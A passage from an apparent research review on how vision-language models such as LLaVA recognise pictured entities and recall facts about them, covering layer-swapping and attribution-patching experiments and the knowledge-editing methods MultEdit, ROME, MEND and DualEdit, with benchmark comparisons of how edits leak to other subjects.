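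To find out when recognition happens, the experimenters swapped the picture partway through a run. For example, while LLaVA-1.5-7B is naming the person in a photograph of LeBron James, they replace the hidden states of all the visual tokens at layer 14 with those from a run on the Spotify logo. The model answers "Spotify", even though the question tokens could draw on the first picture for 13 layers. With swaps at any layer up to 14, the model named the new entity every time. Near layer 20, the balance of answers shifted towards the original entity, and swaps after layer 25 no longer changed the name. The same shift came at layer 17 in LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP and at layer 24 with CLIP.

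The swap shows how late in the model's layers the image can still determine the name, but the model may have recognised the first entity earlier and then overwritten it. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran a second test, holding the visual tokens' hidden states fixed from an early layer until layer 20. Even when the states were frozen from the start, LLaVA-MORE still named almost half of the entities with SigLIP as its vision encoder and over 30% with CLIP. For those entities, the encoder had already supplied enough information. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more layers of processing.

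If late recognition causes the gap in recall, entities that a model can recognise early should show a smaller gap. In LLaVA-MORE with CLIP, the gap was larger for these entities, at 18.2 percentage points against 15.4 for the rest. But the model was also more accurate on them when given their names. As a share of that accuracy, it lost only slightly less on the early group than on the rest (41% against 45%), and the same was true with SigLIP (44% against 50%). Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity may be present in the visual tokens early on but fail to reach the question in time.

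### Searching for the backbone's recall layers

After measuring how much recall VLMs lose when an entity is pictured, Venhoff and colleagues looked for the layers responsible. They compared three LLaVA models, which had lost a lot of accuracy, with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had lost little or none.

Their main method was attribution patching, which estimates the effect of restoring an activation without running the model again for each one. They added noise to the tokens that identify the entity, meaning its name in the backbone and the visual tokens in the VLM. They measured how far the noise shifted the model's predictions for the next word, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The score for one layer's output at token $t$ is

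$$s(t) = \left|\sum_d G_d(t)\left(H_d^{\text{clean}}(t) - H_d^{\text{corrupted}}(t)\right)\right|$$

$H$ is the layer's output, $d$ runs over its components, and the gradient $G$ is the rate at which the divergence changes with each component of the corrupted output. The score is large if moving the output back towards its clean value would strongly affect the predictions. Venhoff and colleagues averaged the score over 100 correctly answered questions per model.

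All the backbones showed the same two sites as GPT-2 XL, one in early layers at the entity's name and one in middle-to-late layers at the last position. When the entity was in a picture, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had both sites, but the three LLaVA models had only the later one.

Venhoff and colleagues then tried to supply what was missing by copying the backbone's early MLP outputs for the name into the VLM. They chose the position where a gradient estimate predicted the most benefit. For each LLaVA model, they tested 100 questions that the backbone answered correctly and the VLM did not. Copying the outputs recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they chose positions at random. Back-patching, which copies the VLM's own later image states into earlier layers, recovered 13%.

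The improvement shows that LLaVA can use these outputs, but it overstates how well they fit. Venhoff and colleagues chose each position by how much it would push the VLM towards the backbone's answer, and random positions gave nearly half the improvement. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they also used Llama-2-7B-chat as the backbone instead of Vicuna. This mismatch could affect both the patching and the measured loss of accuracy, but it doesn't apply to LLaVA-MORE, which showed the largest loss of all 14 models.

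They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the identity of a pictured object from a model's hidden states. The probes used the average state over the question's tokens to classify objects into 50 kinds. They performed poorly in the LLaVA models until the middle-to-late layers, but did well throughout Gemma and Qwen. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) instead applied linear probes to the visual tokens of newer Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. After the first layer, these probes could already distinguish entities the model would recognise from those it wouldn't, with an average score of 83 out of 100. Predicting whether a model will recognise something is easier than identifying it, but the result is consistent with the visual tokens containing useful information from the start.

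Writing out the entity's name before answering should help, because the name then passes through the early layers as text. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by prompting the models to reason step by step. Pixtral-12B improved from 36% to 48%, scoring higher than its backbone, and LLaVA-1.5-13B improved from 28% to 37%. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%, partly because its answers became less structured.

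Reasoning is now standard in VLMs, and recognition has become the main difficulty. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reasoning models on questions about pictured entities. On average, 76.3% of the errors came from identifying the wrong entity, and giving the model the correct name fixed 84.9% of those. Venhoff and colleagues had excluded such errors to isolate recall, so the two results are compatible.

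### Why the traces disagree

The experiments on LLaVA changed different things and asked the model to do different tasks:

| Study | What the experimenters changed | Task | Result in LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Words in the question | Recall a fact | Early MLP layers, 1 to 4 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Visual tokens, by adding noise | Recall a fact | No early MLP site |
| Cohen and colleagues | Visual tokens, by swapping pictures | Name the entity | Picture still decides the name at layer 14 |
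| Zhang, Yadav and colleagues | Attention from question to picture | Describe visible objects | Transfers near layers 0 to 4 and layer 10 |

The results of Basu and colleagues conflict most directly with those of Venhoff and colleagues, since both groups studied factual recall in LLaVA's MLP layers. The difference in what they corrupted could explain much of the conflict. Because Basu and colleagues left the picture intact, their trace may follow only the reference to it. Venhoff and colleagues corrupted the picture itself, so their scores track the information that identifies the building.

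Basu and colleagues' own noise trace showed no early MLP effect in LLaVA either. Noise may not be the reason, because adding noise to the image did reveal an early site in Gemma and Qwen.

The two groups also looked at different positions. Basu and colleagues examined the visual constraint on its own, whereas Venhoff and colleagues combined their scores over the image, the question and the last position. A strong effect at the word "building" could be hard to see in an average over the whole question. Venhoff and colleagues' scores also estimate the effect of restoration rather than measure it directly. Their failure to find the site is therefore weaker evidence than a direct restoration at "building" would be.

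The probe results are harder to reconcile with early recall, because the probes were applied to the question's tokens, which include "this building". If those tokens don't yet identify the Space Needle in layers 1 to 4, the MLP layers there have no basis for recalling its city. But this evidence is limited too, because the probes averaged over the whole question, were trained on only about ten examples per class, and distinguished kinds of object rather than individual buildings.

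The results fit best with a sequence in which LLaVA's early layers process the reference to the picture, its middle layers bring in the identity of the building, and the model recalls the city afterward. Cohen and colleagues' swap could test this if the question asked for the building's city instead of its name. An experimenter would replace the Space Needle's visual states with the Eiffel Tower's at layer 14. If LLaVA answered "Paris", layers 1 to 4 could not have determined the answer.

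## Editing the layer that the trace finds

If LLaVA's early MLP layers supply the facts, changing the weights of one of those layers should change the model's answers. Basu and colleagues tested this with MultEdit, a method that changes one answer by updating a single weight matrix in an early MLP layer. The edits worked well, but they may not confirm the trace, because edits can also work in layers where the trace finds nothing.

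### How MultEdit changes an answer

An MLP layer first expands the hidden state into a longer vector, then multiplies that vector by an output matrix. MultEdit treats this matrix as a lookup table in which the input vector is the key and the output vector is the value (these are unrelated to the keys and values of self-attention). An edit keeps the key and changes the value that the matrix returns for it.

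Suppose LLaVA sees the photograph of the Space Needle and wrongly answers "Portland". The edit takes three steps.

1. The experimenter runs the model on the photograph and the question, and records the key $k$ at the last token of the visual constraint, "building", in the chosen layer.
2. The experimenter leaves the weights alone and treats the layer's output at "building" as a free vector $z$. An optimiser adjusts $z$ until the model gives "Seattle" a high probability, by minimising $-\log P(\text{Seattle})$. The result is the new value, $z^*$.
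3. The experimenter replaces the old output matrix $W'$ with a matrix that turns $k$ into something close to $z^*$.

The third step is a regularised least-squares problem:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \; \|Wk - z^*\|^2 + \lambda \|W - W'\|^2$$

The first term is small when the new matrix returns the wanted value, and the second is small when the new matrix stays close to the old one. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Basu and colleagues chose 0.01 after trying several values. The problem has an exact solution, so this step needs no training and can run on an ordinary processor:

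$$W^* = (\lambda W' + z^*k^T)(\lambda I + kk^T)^{-1}$$

Working out the inverse gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

$$W^* = W' + \frac{(z^* - W'k)\,k^T}{\lambda + k^Tk}$$

The edit adds a single term to the old matrix, which shifts the output for any other key $x$ by $(z^* - W'k)$ times $k^Tx/(\lambda + k^Tk)$. All outputs therefore move along the same line, by an amount proportional to the dot product $k^Tx$.

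### Why edits leak

A case with two dimensions shows the effect. Let $W'$ be the identity matrix, so that the unedited layer returns every key unchanged, and let $k = (1, 2)$, $z^* = (3, 1)$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. The required change is $z^* - W'k = (2, -1)$, and $k^Tk = 5$, so

$$W^* = I + \frac{1}{5.01}\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.399 & 0.798\\-0.200 & 0.601\end{pmatrix}$$

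| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the edited key | (1, 2) | (2.996, 1.002) |
| (2, −1), at right angles to it | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (1, 0), partly overlapping | (1, 0) | (1.40, −0.20) |

The edit gives the edited key almost exactly its intended value and leaves the output for the key at right angles unchanged. But it also unintentionally shifts the output for (1, 0) by about (0.40, −0.20), a fifth of the change made to the edited key's output. If (1, 0) were the key for a question about another building, the edit would push that answer towards "Seattle" too.

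A larger $\lambda$ doesn't make the edit more selective, because the ratio between the intended and unwanted shifts depends only on the keys. With $\lambda = 5$, the edited key would get only halfway to its target, at (2, 1.5), and the unwanted shift would also halve.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues developed for GPT-2 XL, protects other keys more directly. They ran the model on Wikipedia text and used the keys it produced to compute $C = KK^T$, where each column of $K$ is one key. ROME then makes the edited key return its new value $v^*$ exactly, while changing the outputs for the Wikipedia keys as little as possible:

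$$W^* = W' + \frac{(v^* - W'k)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{(C^{-1}k)^Tk}$$

If $C$ were the identity matrix, this would be MultEdit's update with $\lambda = 0$. If ordinary text instead mostly produced keys along (1, 0), so that $C$ had 100 and 1 on its diagonal, the same edit would shift the output for (1, 0) by only about (0.005, −0.002). However, the output for (0, 1), a direction along which ordinary text rarely produces keys, would shift slightly more than under MultEdit.

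In ROME, Meng and colleagues also averaged the key over 50 short random texts placed before the subject's name, so that the edit would not depend on one context. When optimising the value, they penalised changes in how the model continued a phrase such as "Space Needle is a", to preserve its general representation of the subject. MultEdit instead takes its key from one photograph and one question, and its loss contains only the probability of the new answer.

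### Results on LLaVA

Basu and colleagues first tried to correct LLaVA's wrong answers to about 450 questions from Multimodal Known. On average, the edits raised the probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.82. When a language model reworded the questions, the probability was still 0.76. Accuracy on unrelated questions dropped by 1.5%.

They then tried to add new knowledge, using questions about rare landmarks from the Encyclopedic VQA dataset, such as "In which country is this island located?" After the edits, the right answers had an average probability of 0.83, or 0.79 with reworded questions, and accuracy on unrelated questions dropped by 1.4%.

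MultEdit beat two fine-tuning baselines on every measure when correcting wrong answers. One baseline trained all the layers on the new answer, and the other limited how far the weights could move. When adding landmarks, MultEdit did less damage than either baseline to the model's answers to unrelated questions. Among layers 0 to 5, layer 2 gave the best edits.

The small drop on unrelated questions is limited evidence that the edit left other facts intact. The questions came from OK-VQA and Multimodal Movies, so many were about topics such as pastries or film directors, whose keys may overlap little with the key for "building". Meng and colleagues had already found this kind of test insensitive in GPT-2 XL, where fine-tuning one layer lowered accuracy on unrelated facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%. They also tested neighbouring subjects, which shared the original answer and should have kept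 it. The share of prompts about these subjects on which the model still preferred that answer fell from 78.1% to 40.4% after fine-tuning, but only to 75.4% after ROME.

Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out, as when one answer goes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right. Most later benchmarks avoid this by checking whether each answer stays the same after the edit.

### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

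Basu and colleagues present MultEdit as a validation of their traces. In their comparison, edits to early layers raised the probability of the right answer the most, but edits to middle and late layers also raised it.

Part of this pattern could arise regardless of where the facts are stored. MultEdit searches for any vector at "building" that makes "Seattle" likely, so it needs only a layer whose output can still reach the last position. In LLaVA, the attention contributions from "building" to the last token peak in layers 16 and 17. An edit below those layers can reach the last token through that attention, while an edit far above them has fewer chances to affect the answer. This would explain why late edits do worse, but not why early edits do better than middle ones.

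The choice of questions also weakens the link between the edits and the traces. LLaVA had answered the first set incorrectly, and Basu and colleagues chose the second because VLMs struggle with rare landmarks. The edits mostly inserted answers that the model had failed to produce, so they could succeed without replacing a stored fact that a trace had located.

Hase and colleagues found almost no relation between tracing and editing in GPT-J, so they tested other kinds of edits that might show one. Besides inserting false facts, they tried erasing a known fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the answer it had produced when its input was noisy. In another variant, fact forcing, they added noise to the subject, as in a trace, and edited the model to still give the right answer. For the edits, they used ROME, its successor MEMIT, and fine-tuning on one or five layers.

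On average across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2%. Tracing results were most strongly related to edit success for fact forcing with fine-tuning, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the trace to choose the layer.

The edits may have worked so well at nearly every layer that they left little variation for a trace to predict, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the lack of relation between tracing results and edit success. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of relation when they scored edits on reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL.

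Tracing may identify the right token even if it doesn't identify the right layer. ROME works best at the last token of the subject, where Meng and colleagues' traces showed the strongest early effects. Hase and colleagues accept this as a useful result of tracing, but note that nobody had tested the match fact by fact.

Hase and colleagues believe that tracing and editing answer different questions. If they're right, their result doesn't refute the traces in LLaVA, and MultEdit's success doesn't confirm them.

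Basu and colleagues compared only averages. A stronger test would trace individual questions that LLaVA answers correctly. For each question, it would edit the model at every layer in turn to give a false answer, then check whether the layer where the edit worked best matched the peak of that question's trace.

### Changing the photograph

Basu and colleagues tested generalisation by rewording the question but kept the same photograph. Two further tests would show what the edit had attached the new answer to.

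The first test uses another photograph of the Space Needle, perhaps from a different side. If LLaVA goes back to "Portland", the edit works only for the original picture. But answering "Seattle" isn't enough, because an edit that made LLaVA say "Seattle" for any picture would also pass.

In the second test, LLaVA gets the same question about a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and should still answer "Paris". If it answers "Seattle", the edit has changed its response to the words "this building" rather than its knowledge of the Space Needle.

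The Eiffel Tower test bears on the dispute about the early layers. If layer 2 recalls facts about a particular building, its key at "building" must differ between buildings, and an edit could be specific. If the layer only processes a reference to the picture, the keys should be nearly identical and the edit should affect every building. An experimenter could check this before editing by recording the keys for both photographs and computing $k^Tx/k^Tk$. A value near 1 would mean that the edit would shift the layer's output for the Eiffel Tower almost as much as for the Space Needle.

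Several later benchmarks include tests like these, though none of those described below covers MultEdit. The closest to the Eiffel Tower test is EC-Bench, which Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*. They edited whom or what a model recognises in a picture, for example by making it call a photograph of Joe Biden "Donald Trump". They then tried other photographs of the same person or thing, and photographs of others that looked similar. They compared fine-tuning with MEND, which trains a separate network to produce the weight changes. These are their scores for LLaVA-1.5, in per cent:

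| Edit | New name, edited photo | New name, another photo | Similar-looking others unchanged | Confusion in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 32.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuning, deep layers | 99.4 | 99.4 | 24.3 | 99.1 |
| Fine-tuning, shallow layers | 99.5 | 97.1 | 38.7 | 45.1 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 99.9 | 96.4 | 18.8 | 26.1 |
| MEND, deep layers | 99.0 | 98.9 | 86.8 | 97.2 |
| MEND, shallow layers | 98.6 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 59.7 |

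Every edit in the table passed the test with another photograph, but fine-tuning also changed most answers about similar-looking people and things. An experimenter therefore learns little from a good score on a second photograph without also testing a different subject.

For the last column, Wu and colleagues asked the edited model for Biden's full name without showing it a picture, and measured how often it answered "Donald Trump". Deep edits caused this answer almost every time. The edited models also tended to give facts about the original person when asked, for example, which university the person in the photograph had attended. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models still recognised Biden and had merely learned to call him Trump.

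Shallow edits caused much less confusion, which supports editing early layers. But Wu and colleagues explain this differently from Basu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues argue that a shallow edit acts while the model is still identifying the person in the picture, before it recalls any facts about them. On this view, the early layers are a good place to change an identity, whether or not they hold facts such as the city where a building stands.

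Other methods work in the middle layers. *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing* (2024) presents VisEdit, which adds a small trainable module to the visual representations in layers that contribute strongly to the answer. *DualEdit* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds one module for text at layer 16 and another for visual tokens at layer 19, with a gate that activates them only when the last token's hidden state resembles the one from the edited example.

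On E-VQA, an editing dataset unrelated to Encyclopedic VQA, LLaVA-1.5 edited with DualEdit gave the wanted answer 96.9% of the time, and 96.2% when the image was changed. DualEdit left 99.6% of answers to unrelated image questions unchanged, compared with 91.1% for VisEdit. Both the images and the questions in that comparison were unrelated to the edit, so the scores don't show whether DualEdit's gate would stay closed for the Eiffel Tower.

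Shi and colleagues also compared layers in another VLM, BLIP2-OPT, without the gate. Modules at layers 1 and 2 produced the wanted answer 93.5% of the time but preserved only 31.3% of answers to unrelated image questions. Modules at layers 16 and 19 did better on both measures, scoring 98.3% and 72.0%. The best layers for MultEdit could still be different, because it changes an MLP matrix, whereas DualEdit adds modules.

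Fine-tuned LLaVA had scored 95.5% on second photographs in an older benchmark, VLKEB, so Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a harder one, *MMKE-Bench*, which replaces short facts with longer descriptions. When they edited descriptions of pictured entities, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 scored 49.5% on the edited photograph and 49.3% on another one, so changing the photograph again made little difference. Leakage was a larger problem, as fine-tuning preserved only 17.6% of the model's answers to unrelated image questions, while MEND preserved 75.3%.

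The second photograph matters more when the edit concerns a category of things rather than one particular thing. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught newer models to recognise items such as the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. Their second photograph usually showed a different example of the same item. With its last language layer fine-tuned, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right name for every edited photograph but for only 70.3% of the second photographs. With GRACE, which stores each edit and applies it only to very similar inputs, accuracy fell from 100% on the edited photographs to 6.4% on the second ones. GRACE preserved 99.2% of answers to unrelated image questions, mainly because its edits hardly ever applied.

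Nikandrou and colleagues also tested whether a model that had learned to recognise an item could recall facts about it. After teaching a model to recognise a nadaswaram, for example, they might show the photograph again and ask in which region people play this instrument at weddings. Across models and methods, accuracy on such questions was between about 8% and 28%, and most answers were the same as before the edit. The models probably lacked some of the facts from the start, since Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered only 39.3% of the benchmark's factual questions even when the text named the item.

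They suggest that late recognition may also be responsible, since most of the methods edit the second half of the language model. Fine-tuning the module between the vision encoder and the language model should avoid this delay, but accuracy on these questions was only 2 to 5 points higher than with fine-tuning the last layer. So editing earlier, at least with this method, is not enough to connect a newly recognised object to what the model knows about it.
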